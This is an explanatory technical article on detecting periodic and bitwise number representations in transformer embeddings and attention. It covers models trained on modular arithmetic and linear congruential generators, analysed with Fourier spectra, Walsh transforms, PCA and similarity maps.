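# Detecting learned periodic or bitwise structure in transformer embeddings and attention

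## How a network can store a number as remainders or bits

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. When the symbols stand for whole numbers, training sometimes leaves a regular pattern in the network's internal vectors. Numbers with the same remainder may lie close together, the numbers may fall on a circle, or separate directions may record separate binary digits. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, look for these patterns because they are clues to how a network calculates. Arithmetic suits this work well because a researcher can write down beforehand exactly what a remainder or a binary digit would look like inside the network, and then check for it. Much of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on a single arithmetic task,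 and some comes from the number tokens of ordinary language models.

### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A transformer works from a fixed vocabulary of symbols called tokens. In a language model a token is usually a piece of a word, while in most of the arithmetic experiments it is a whole integer. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) defines the first step of the computation as a table look-up. The embedding matrix has one column for each token, and that column, the token embedding, is the vector that represents the token. Training sets the values in the matrix. The model usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because without it the network would treat the sequence as unordered.

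Attention moves information between positions. The vector at the current position yields a query q, and each position t in the context yields a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The attention weight on position t is

αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. In models that predict the next token, a mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero. One set of queries, keys and values makes up an attention head, and a layer often runs several heads side by side.

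The multilayer perceptron (MLP) comes after attention and processes the vector at each position separately. It applies a linear map, then a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), then another linear map. At the end of the network, a matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the entry with the highest score is the prediction.

Nothing in the architecture marks token 7 as the successor of token 6, as odd, or as 111 in binary. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) deliberately presented numbers to the network as abstract symbols, never in decimal notation. The paper points out that, for a prime p, a network therefore cannot tell addition modulo p − 1 from multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo p. For example, when p = 5, the powers of 2 with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3 leave remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying 4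 by 3 corresponds to adding their exponents, 2 and 3, which gives 5, or 1 modulo 4. The result matches because 2 to the power 1 is 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Replacing each number with its exponent turns the multiplication table modulo 5 into the addition table modulo 4.

Any order in a trained embedding matrix must come from how the tokens relate to each other in the training data. That order may differ from the one an analyst chooses for laying out the numbers. For example, the embeddings of a model trained on multiplication could form a perfect circle when the numbers are ordered by exponent, but look scrambled in counting order.

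### Lines, circles and binary digits

The simplest way to store a number n in a vector is to move the embedding along one direction in proportion to n, which preserves the numbers' size and order.

A network can store a remainder as a position on a circle. Two coordinates of the embedding hold cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), where T is the period, so n and n + T land on the same point. If T is a whole number, the position gives only the remainder of n after division by T, written n mod T. Numbers that share a remainder form a residue class mod T. Adding 5 to n rotates the point by 5/T of a full turn, whatever n is, and adding other numbers works the same way. Several circles together can hold more information than one. For example, a circle of period 3 and a circle of period 16 together determine n mod 48.

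The period doesn't have to be a whole number. If 113 numbers wrap around a circle 14 times, the period is 113/14, or about 8.07, and each number still has its own point. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that transformers trained to add modulo 113 develop circles of this kind.

A network can also store a number n as binary digits, or bits. These are the coefficients in n = α₀ + 2α₁ + 4α₂ + …, where each α is 0 or 1, and each bit gets its own direction. As n counts up from 0, bit 0 runs 0, 1, 0, 1; bit 1 runs 0, 0, 1, 1; and bit 2 runs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. In general, bit w is 0 when n mod 2^(w+1) is below 2^w and 1 otherwise, so it repeats every 2^(w+1) numbers.

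Bits are therefore periodic too, and a search for periodic structure will find them as well as circles. With period 2, the two schemes are identical, because cos(πn) is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the "circle" is two points that encode bit 0. With period 4, both schemes place the four residue classes at the corners of a square, but in a different order. A circle puts 2 opposite 0, while two directions that hold bits 0 and 1 put 3 opposite 0, because 3 differs from 0 in both bits. Seeing four clusters in a plot is not enough to tell which scheme a model has learned; the researcher has to check which clusters are opposite each other.

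### The residue number system

Both test beds below use arithmetic that wraps around at some modulus m, so only some remainders are useful. The remainder mod T keeps cycling regularly across the wrap only when T divides m. With m = 113, for example, parity fails to alternate at the wrap because 112 and the 0 that follows it are both even. With m = 2352, the last number before 0 is 2351, which is odd, so parity keeps alternating.

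When m has several prime factors, the residue number system represents a number by its remainders modulo the prime-power factors of m. Since 2352 = 2⁴ · 3 · 7², the factors are 16, 3 and 49, and the number 1000 becomes (8, 1, 20). No other number from 0 to 2351 has the same three remainders, because no two of the factors share a divisor greater than 1. Addition works on each remainder separately. The number 1500 becomes (12, 0, 30), and adding it to 1000 gives (20, 1, 50), which reduces to (4, 1, 1). These are the remainders of 148, which equals 2500 − 2352.

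Each remainder splits further into digits in the base of its own prime. In the example, 8 is 1000 in base 2, and 20 is 26 in base 7 (two sevens and six), so seven small digits describe the whole number: four in base 2, one in base 3 and two in base 7. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, kept 2352 out of one model's training data and used it as a test modulus, a case where a model would need to combine remainders for different primes. A modulus such as 2048 = 2¹¹ has only one prime factor, so the residue number system reduces to the ordinary eleven bits. A prime modulus such as 113 offers no smaller remainders to work with, but a network can still use circles with fractional periods. With a period of 113/14, for example, 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns and return to the start.

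### Modular addition

Power and colleagues treated modular arithmetic as a table with missing entries. They wrote each equation, such as a + b = c modulo 97, as a short sequence of tokens, trained the network on a random subset of all possible equations, and tested whether it could complete the rest. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The input was "a b =", and the network had to produce the sum at the position of the equals sign. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

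The task is small enough for a researcher to run a model on every possible input. It also helps distinguish memorisation from a general method, because a network that had only memorised its training pairs would have no way to work out the others. Networks often fit the training set early and begin to answer unseen pairs correctly much later, a delay that Power and colleagues named grokking. In their most dramatic example, division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen equations took close to a million steps to reach that level. A researcher who inspects the embeddings between those two points may be looking mostly at memorised answers.

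### Linear congruential generators

The other test bed is a sequence. A pseudorandom number generator is a deterministic rule whose output looks random, and the linear congruential generator (LCG) is one of the oldest. It has a modulus m, a multiplier a and an increment c, and it produces each number from the last:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + c mod m.

Tao and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. In the easier version, the modulus m is fixed and the test sequences use values of a and c that never occurred in training, so the model has to infer the rule from the sequence. In the harder version, the test modulus is also new. For their largest moduli, up to 2³², they split each number into several tokens, one for each digit in a base such as 256, so the tokenizer supplies part of the digit structure. Their analysis of embeddings and attention uses models with one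 token per integer, which have to learn any digit structure during training.

An LCG repeats after at most m steps. Hull and Dobell (1962), in *Random number generators*, gave the conditions for the full period of m: c and m have no common factor; every prime factor of m divides a − 1; and if 4 divides m, then 4 also divides a − 1. The rule x → 5x + 3 mod 16 meets all three, so starting from 0 it passes through every number below 16 before repeating. If the multiplier is 3 instead of 5, a − 1 is 2, so the last condition fails and the sequence starting from 0 repeats after eight steps (0, 3, 12, 7, 8, 11, 4, 15). Tao and colleagues tested only on full-period sequences, which matters because a model can predict a short-period sequence by copying the values from one cycle earlier.

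The full-period example looks irregular, but its remainders are not:

| Quantity | Values over 16 steps | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 | 16 steps |
| x mod 8 (lowest three bits) | 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1 | 8 steps |
| x mod 4 (lowest two bits) | 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1 | 4 steps |
| x mod 2 (lowest bit) | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 steps |

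Only the top bit takes the full 16 steps to repeat. Tao and colleagues give a proof for any power-of-two modulus. Any x is the sum of its lowest k bits, z, and a multiple of 2^k. Multiplying that multiple by a gives another multiple of 2^k, so the higher part of x has no effect on the lowest k bits of the next number. Those bits follow z → a·z + c mod 2^k, which is itself an LCG with a smaller modulus. The conditions for a full period still hold, so the lowest k bits repeat every 2^k steps. In the example, the lowest two bits follow z → 5z + 3 mod 4, which is the same as subtracting 1 mod 4 at each step, as the table shows.

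The same argument works for other primes. If the modulus is 2352 and the period is full, the remainder mod 7 repeats every 7 steps and the remainder mod 49 every 49.

A bit thus has a period in two different senses. Bit w repeats every 2^(w+1) numbers along the number line, which is a fact about binary notation and can show up in the token embeddings. In a full-period LCG with a power-of-two modulus, bit w also repeats every 2^(w+1) steps along the sequence, and this can show up in the distances at which attention places its weight. (Tao and colleagues number the bits from 1, and so give the w-th bit a period of 2^w.)

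Looking further back makes the sequence easier. Applying the rule r times in a row gives another rule of the same form,

xₜ₊ᵣ = aʳ·xₜ + c·(1 + a + … + aʳ⁻¹) mod m.

In the example with r = 4, the new multiplier is 625, which is 1 mod 16, and the new increment is 3 · 156 = 468, which is 4 mod 16. Each group of four steps of this irregular-looking rule therefore adds 4 mod 16, taking 0 to 4, then 8, then 12, or 3 to 7, then 11, then 15. With r = 8, eight steps add 8, which flips the top bit and leaves the other three unchanged. A model that attends to the number a suitable power of two steps back can copy the low bits and compute only the high ones.

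The low bits of a linear congruential generator (LCG) are well known to be weak. To counter this, O'Neill (2014), in *PCG*, introduced the permuted congruential generator (PCG), which keeps the LCG state hidden and scrambles its bits to produce the output, using shifts, rotations, truncation and XOR (which gives 1 where two bits differ). The top bits of the state control the final rotation or shift, so every output bit has the full period. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on PCGs, the family that includes the default generator in the Python library NumPy, and still found embeddings that cluster by bit pattern.

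### Present, decodable and used

A claim that a network "stores numbers as remainders" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. The pattern may be present, meaning the vectors have some regularity with the right period. It may be decodable, meaning a simple classifier can read an individual number's remainder from its vector. Or the model may use the pattern, meaning its predictions depend on it.

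Number embeddings can contain a periodic signal even when a linear classifier cannot read the remainder from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had the stronger periodic signal at period 10, but a linear classifier trained to read n mod 10 from them did no better than chance. The same kind of classifier did well on the transformer's embeddings.

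A construction from Fu and colleagues' proof shows how a periodic signal can be present but not linearly decodable. In the simplest case, period 2, each number n gets a single coordinate, A times its remainder mod 2 plus B times the whole part of n/2. Over a full range of numbers, the average odd number sits a distance A from the average even number whatever B is, so the periodic signal is always present. If B is tiny, the even and odd numbers form two clumps, and a single cut separates them. If B equals 2A, the coordinate is just A·n, so odd and even numbers alternate along a line, and over a long range no single cut does much better than guessing. Fu and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier can beat chance on n mod T only if there is power at period T or its harmonics.

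A network can store a number as remainders or bits without using them. In the model that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, the embedding matrix had appreciable power at six frequencies, but only five seemed to matter in later layers. To show that the model relied on those five, they had to remove frequencies and measure performance. Removing the five reduced performance to chance, and removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

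A negative result on the embeddings also does not rule out that the model uses remainders. The attention and MLP layers may compute a remainder that is not visible in the embedding matrix, or extract one that a linear classifier misses. For example, on a circle of period 4, the even classes 0 and 2 lie opposite each other, as do the odd classes 1 and 3, so no straight line separates even from odd. A small MLP could still recover parity, because each number's position on the circle determines it.

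## Fourier spectra of token embeddings

A researcher who isn't sure which periods to expect in a trained embedding matrix can start with a Fourier transform. It measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at every available period at once, and needs no labels or further training.

### Computing the spectrum

Fu and colleagues set out the procedure for number tokens:

1. Stack the token embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(N − 1) in numerical order, so that each embedding dimension becomes a sequence of N values.
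2. Take the discrete Fourier transform of each sequence.
3. At each frequency, add up the power over all the dimensions.
4. Divide by the median power across frequencies.
5. Look for Fourier spikes, meaning frequencies whose power stands well above that of their neighbours.

The transform in step 2 is

F_ν = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), with ν = k/N and k = 0, 1, …, N − 1,

and the power in step 3 is ‖F_ν‖², the sum of the squared magnitudes of the d entries of F_ν. The whole number k counts the cycles that fit into the range, so the period is N/k. If the embeddings repeat with that period, the terms of the sum reinforce each other; otherwise they mostly cancel. The value at k = 0 only reflects the average embedding, and analysts ignore it. Adding over dimensions matters because training can lay a pattern along any direction in the embedding space, and the total stays the same however that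 space is rotated.

The median is a good baseline because a few spikes barely change it. How far above it a spike must rise to count is a convention. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) counts a frequency as important if its norm (the square root of its power) exceeds five times the median norm.

Half of the spectrum is redundant because embeddings are real-valued. Replacing k with N − k only flips the sign of the imaginary part of F_ν and leaves the power unchanged. Geometrically, a step of 14/113 of a turn clockwise lands on the same point as a step of 99/113 anticlockwise. With N = 113, this leaves 56 distinct nonzero frequencies. When N is even, k = N/2 pairs with itself and corresponds to the alternating pattern that separates even numbers from odd ones.

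The choice of N limits which periods the spectrum can resolve. The available periods are N, N/2, N/3 and so on down to about 2, so the gaps between long periods are wide. With N = 1000, there is nothing between 500 and 1000. A period that divides N falls exactly on one frequency. Fu and colleagues used the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token for the Llama-3 language models, and the periods where pretrained models have their spikes (2, 5 and 10) all divide 1000. Period 3 would need k = 333.3, so about 68% of its power falls on k = 333 and 17% on k = 334, with the rest spread thinly over other frequencies. Leaving out the number 999 fixes this, because 3 divides 999. To distinguish two nearby periods, their frequencies should differ by at least 1/N, so separating period 10 from period 11 takes about 110 numbers. For a modular task, the natural N is the modulus, because the arithmetic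 wraps around there.

Peaks at the lowest frequencies are not necessarily evidence of periodicity. An embedding that grows linearly with n, without repeating, has power proportional to 1/sin²(πk/N), which is largest at k = 1 and about four times smaller at k = 2. This happens because the transform treats the range as a loop, so the drop from N − 1 back to 0 looks like part of a repeating pattern.

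### Addition modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues studied the original example, an addition model whose token embeddings have six notable frequencies out of 56. They called the five that matter in later layers the key frequencies. These are k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, with periods from 2.17 to 8.07.

The embedding spectrum alone could not have singled out the five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also took the Fourier transform, along the output numbers, of the matrix that maps MLP neurons to output scores. Sines and cosines at the five key frequencies reproduced that matrix with a residual of less than 0.55% of its norm. The sixth frequency in the embedding spectrum had no matching component in this matrix.

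Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, also had sparse spectra, but at other frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31. A researcher who repeats the experiment should therefore expect a few sharp spikes at different frequencies.

To put a number on sparsity, Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For n frequencies whose norms in ascending order are x₁, …, xₙ,

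G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)·xᵢ / (n · Σᵢ xᵢ).

The score is 0 for a perfectly flat spectrum and 1 − 1/n for a spectrum with all its weight on one of n frequencies. A spectrum with five equal spikes among 56 frequencies, and zero weight on the rest, would score 0.91. Embeddings from networks that learned to generalise under weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) scored between 0.55 and 0.80 across different training-set sizes, depths and prime moduli.

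The coefficient depends on when and how the network was trained. In the main model it rose sharply only between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, after most of the addition mechanism had formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a larger effect. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay had coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26, yet all answered at least about 99.6% of unseen sums correctly. Cosines at their key frequencies still accounted for 71% to 89% of the variance in their output scores, so a flat embedding spectrum is weak evidence that a network lacks a periodic method.

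### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network does with its circles. Take one key frequency and write w = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the two inputs. Attention and the MLP then combine these into the position of the sum on the same circle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

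Both lines contain products of the two inputs, which no linear map can form. Two of the four attention heads form some of these products, because a head multiplies attention weights by values, and both vary with the inputs at the same frequency. Most MLP neurons also depend mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency explains over 85% of the variance.

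The last step scores every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).

This step is linear, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store. The result reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the correct sum modulo 113.

For example, 100 + 20 equals 7 modulo 113. At k = 14, each number n sits 14n steps around a circle of 113 steps, so 100 is at step 44, 20 is at step 54, and their sum points to step 98, the position of 7. But 15 is at step 97, so on this circle alone the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. At k = 35, 7 and 15 are at steps 19 and 73, nearly opposite each other, and 15 scores −0.99. With equal weight on all five key frequencies, 7 gets a total of 5 and 15 gets about 1.4. Any one frequency gives each number its own point, but the network needs several to separate the right answer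 clearly from wrong ones.

A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and the results of experiments that removed frequencies were consistent with this account.

### Telling bits from circles

The spectrum is less decisive when the candidates are binary digits. For the numbers 0 to 7, the third bit, with 0 coded as +1 and 1 as −1, gives the sequence +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1. Its power at frequency k/8 is 1/(2·sin²(πk/8)) for odd k and zero for even k, which is 3.41 at frequencies 1/8 and 7/8 and 0.59 at 3/8 and 5/8. A circle for n mod 8, with coordinates cos(2πn/8) and sin(2πn/8), has power 4 at 1/8 and 7/8 and zero elsewhere.

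| Pattern over 0 to 7 | 1/8 and 7/8 | 2/8 and 6/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 | 4/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third bit | 3.41 each | 0 | 0.59 each | 0 |
| Circle of period 8 | 4 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three bits | 3.41 each | 4 each | 0.59 each | 8 |
| Circles of periods 8 and 4, plus parity | 4 each | 4 each | 0 | 8 |

Bitwise and circular encodings with period 8 have their largest peak at the same frequency, so a peak at a power-of-two period does not by itself distinguish them. The square wave produced by a bit also has odd harmonics, which are smaller peaks at odd multiples of the basic frequency, while the sine wave produced by a circle does not. The third harmonic has 17% of the main peak's power at period 8 and 12% at period 16, and its share approaches one ninth for long periods, so noise could easily hide it.

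The second bit, which has period 4, has no extra harmonics. Its values repeat as +1, +1, −1, −1 and lie exactly on a cosine of amplitude √2, so its spectrum has the same shape as that of a circle.

A visible third harmonic also doesn't prove that the network stores a bit, because two separate circles, one of period 8 and one of period 8/3, could produce the same peaks. Step 3 of the procedure discards each component's direction in the embedding space, which would distinguish the two cases. A bit and all its harmonics lie along one direction, while a circle needs two directions and a second circle may need two more. A researcher who finds suspicious harmonics can compare the directions of the original vectors F_ν.

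### Matching the basis to the operation

A more direct test for bits replaces the sines and cosines with Walsh functions. Each Walsh function picks out some of the binary digits and equals +1 when an even number of them are 1, and −1 otherwise. Expanding a sequence in these functions is called the Walsh–Hadamard transform. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the XOR of two bits needs only one function in this basis, while AND needs four.

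In the eight-number example, the third bit is itself a Walsh function, so its total power, 8, goes to a single Walsh coefficient. The power of the circle of period 8 is split among four: 3.41 for the third bit alone, 3.41 for the third bit combined with the second, 0.59 for the third combined with the first, and 0.59 for all three together. Each pattern is sparse in one basis and spread out in the other, so running both transforms separates the two schemes better than running either alone.

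*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gives a rule for choosing the basis for any group, which is a set with an operation that combines two elements into a third and that an inverse element can always undo. For a finite group, the basis comes from its irreducible representations, the smallest building blocks of every way to write its elements as matrices. For addition modulo 113, these are the rotations at each frequency, so Fourier frequencies are a special case.

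The same rule covers operations where order matters. Chughtai and colleagues trained an MLP to compose the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Its embedding matrices spanned only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions. One representation, made of 4 × 4 matrices, accounted for 16 of them, and a single number recording whether a rearrangement is even or odd accounted for the last. An ordinary Fourier transform would help little here because the rearrangements have no natural order along a line or a circle.

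For operations where order does not matter, one formula covers both addition and XOR. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, describe each element by several coordinates g₁, …, g_d, where coordinate j wraps around at nⱼ. The basis functions are products of one wave per coordinate:

exp(2πi·k₁g₁/n₁) × … × exp(2πi·k_d·g_d/n_d).

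A single coordinate gives the ordinary Fourier modes. If every coordinate is a bit (each nⱼ is 2), the waves take only the values +1 and −1, and their products are the Walsh functions. Each Walsh function equals its own complex conjugate, so bits need no sine and cosine pairs.

The residue number system falls between these two cases and is easier to find than bits. When the factors of the modulus are pairwise coprime, the products of waves are the ordinary Fourier modes under new labels. With the modulus 2352 = 16 · 3 · 49, a circle for the remainder mod 3 appears at k = 784, circles for the remainder mod 16 at multiples of 147, and circles for the remainder mod 49 at multiples of 48. An ordinary spectrum over all 2352 numbers would show them all. The problem of harmonics returns only when 16 is split into bits or 49 into base-7 digits.

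Hwang, Bae and Lee, in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, tested the link between circles and factors by giving networks embeddings with one circle per prime. They trained the networks on arithmetic with square-free composite moduli. Disabling a circle that the modulus should require cut accuracy by 0.60 to 0.92, whereas disabling the others mostly had no measurable effect.

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the structure of the training data to explain why training should find the matching basis. For a fixed first input x in an addition problem, the data pair every second input y with the answer x + y, so the matrix that marks these pairs is a shift by x places. Shifts give the same result in any order, so the matrices for all values of x share one set of eigenvectors (vectors that a matrix only rescales), which are the Fourier modes. When the weights are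 small, the main terms of the training update separate in this basis, so each frequency grows or fades almost independently of the rest. For XOR, the same argument leads to the Walsh functions.

Wang and colleagues tested the XOR prediction on a two-layer network trained on the numbers 0 to 63. The neurons that grew during training concentrated on single Walsh functions, with the same function in a neuron's input and output weights. In a small test with addition modulo 7, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of those it was the frequency the simplified equations had predicted. These networks have no attention, and the derivation covers only the dominant terms of training when the weights are small. Its relevance to transformers depends on the similar patterns that others have found in them.

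### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

For multiplication modulo a prime, the right Fourier basis is built on exponents, which turn multiplication into addition. Nguyen trained a transformer with Nanda and colleagues' architecture and settings to multiply modulo 113, excluding 0. Each of the 112 remaining numbers a equals 3^α mod 113 for exactly one exponent α from 0 to 111, called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 112. The basis functions, called the characters of the multiplicative group, are therefore ordinary waves in α. To compute the spectrum, the analyst sorts the rows of the embedding matrix by exponent and applies the usual Fourier transform with N = 112.

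| Measure | Counting order | Exponent order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies above five times the median norm | 0 | 4 |
| MLP neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. The last has period 2 in the exponent, so it separates squares modulo 113 from non-squares. Earlier studies of multiplication reported that networks use all frequencies, which Nguyen attributes to the studies' use of counting order. Nguyen's finding held for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each, and for about 80% of random seeds at 113.

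Reordering rows is powerful but can mislead if the analyst picks the order by looking at the embeddings. The 112 rows can be arranged in so many ways that searching through them could make noise look periodic. Nguyen's order avoids this problem because it follows from the task. The analyst chooses only which number to take powers of, and a different choice relabels the frequencies without changing how sparse the spectrum is.

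### When the structure is only locally a group

Multiplication modulo a composite number is harder because some nonzero numbers have no inverse. For example, no number multiplied by 5 gives 1 modulo 165 = 3 · 5 · 11. The 165 numbers therefore do not form a group under multiplication, and no single set of characters fits all of them.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained a one-layer transformer on this full table. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Because no square greater than 1 divides 165, each class forms a group under multiplication modulo 165. For example, one class contains the ten numbers whose greatest common divisor with 165 is 15 (15, 30, 45 and so on up to 150). Multiplying any of them by 45 leaves it unchanged, so 45 is the identity element, and every number in the class has an inverse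 within it.

With the rows in counting order, the embedding spectrum had some periodic bands that were hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues then split the embedding matrix by class, ordered the rows of each class by its own exponents, and took the Fourier transform of each block. Classes with more than one independent exponent needed a multidimensional transform. After this, a few frequencies held nearly all the power. The last column below gives the share of power that the same number of frequencies would hold in a flat spectrum.

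| Greatest common divisor with 165 | Numbers in class | Key frequencies | Share of power | Share if flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 18% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 26% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 57% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 44% |

Most of the evidence comes from the large classes, because in a class of eight numbers, four frequencies are already more than half of those available. Chen and colleagues left out the three smallest classes for a similar reason. For larger classes, the network also appeared to reuse the frequencies of the smaller groups that make them up, which suggests that it does not learn each class from scratch.

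If the network computes with these local characters, they should predict its output scores. They explained 71% of the variance in the largest class, where both inputs have inverses, and up to 99% in one of the small classes, so a sizeable part of the computation in the largest class remains unexplained. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational because they did not intervene on the network.

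The method also requires a modulus with no repeated prime factor. Modulo 8, the numbers 2 and 6 are in the same class because each has greatest common divisor 2 with 8, but their product is 4, which is in a different class. Such classes are not groups and have no characters of their own, so multiplication modulo a power of two does not yet have an equivalent basis in which to look for a sparse spectrum.

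## Principal component projections and similarity maps of token embeddings

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the token embeddings vary most, and the analyst then looks for a property of the numbers that matches each direction. Unlike a Fourier spectrum, PCA does not depend on the order of the numbers. It can therefore reveal structure nobody thought to look for, such as clusters of numbers with similar bit patterns. The drawback is that the analyst picks the labels, often after seeing the plot.

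### Computing and labelling the components

PCA builds new variables that are uncorrelated with each other and that capture, one after another, as much variance as possible, as Jolliffe and Cadima explain in *Principal component analysis* (2016). For N token embeddings with mean μ, the analyst computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σₙ (e(n) − μ)(e(n) − μ)ᵀ

and its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, in descending order of their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. Each eigenvector is a principal component. Token n has the score zₖ(n) = vₖ · (e(n) − μ) on component k, and that component's share of the variance is λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ.

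An analyst gives a component a meaning in three steps:

1. Plot all the tokens by their scores, usually on two components at a time.
2. Colour each token by a candidate property, such as its remainder mod 4 or the number of 1s in its binary form.
3. Measure how closely the property matches the scores.

For a count, an ordinary correlation coefficient will do in step 3. Remainders are categories, so a better measure is the share of the component's variance that lies between groups,

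η² = Σ_g N_g·z̄_g² / Σₙ z(n)²,

where group g has N_g tokens and mean score z̄_g. The value is 1 if all tokens with the same remainder have the same score. Random assignment of N tokens to G groups gives (G − 1)/(N − 1) on average, so labels with many groups start from a higher baseline.

A high correlation can still point to the wrong property. Suppose a component perfectly tracks the number of 1s in 8-bit tokens. Its correlation with the tokens' numerical values would be 0.61, because larger numbers tend to have more 1s. An analyst who tested only numerical value might conclude that the component stores it.

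Some principal components can be interpreted only in pairs. The cosine and sine directions of a circle have equal variance, so any rotation of the two axes fits equally well, and PCA returns an arbitrary one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive such pairs for calendar words in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assuming that how often two words occur together depends only on their distance around the cycle. An analyst who expects circles should therefore plot neighbouring components against each other before labelling either one.

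### Cosine-similarity maps

The cosine similarity of two token embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(i, j) = e(i)·e(j) / (‖e(i)‖ ‖e(j)‖).

A map of the similarity between every pair of token embeddings uses all the dimensions at once, so the analyst doesn't have to choose principal components. When the tokens are in counting order, periodic structure appears as bright diagonal stripes.

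The similarity map can also help distinguish circular structure from bitwise structure. The table below compares two made-up embeddings of the numbers mod 8, one that uses parity and circles of periods 4 and 8, and one that uses a separate direction for each bit. In both, the patterns of period 2, 4 and 8 contribute 3, 2 and 1 units of squared length, respectively.

| Pair of numbers | Distance | Similarity with circles | Similarity with bits |
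|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.67 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −0.38 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 and 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

If the embeddings place numbers on circles, similarity depends only on the distance between two numbers, so each diagonal of the map is constant. The values along a diagonal vary if the embeddings encode bits, because neighbours can differ in one binary digit (0 and 1) or in three (3 and 4). Similarity rises from distance 1 to 2, 4 and 8 in both cases, so that rise alone cannot distinguish them.

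A few oversized dimensions can distort a similarity map. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between tokens in transformer language models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares cosine and rank-based measures in nineteen text encoders before and after removing such dimensions, and attributes the differences between the measures to them. Both papers study text, and small arithmetic models may not have this problem, but an analyst can easily check by subtracting the mean embedding, rescaling each dimension to equal variance and seeing whether the stripes remain.

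### LCGs with a fixed modulus

Tao and colleagues applied both methods to a one-layer, single-head transformer they trained on LCGs with modulus 2048. Its embeddings have 768 dimensions. The model uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score possible outputs, so structure in the matrix may serve either purpose.

The first component splits the 2048 numbers into even and odd. The numbers form four clusters on the second and third components, one for each remainder mod 4. Tao and colleagues also found directions that group numbers by their remainders modulo other powers of two, which they illustrated with the top six components of a model for modulus 512.

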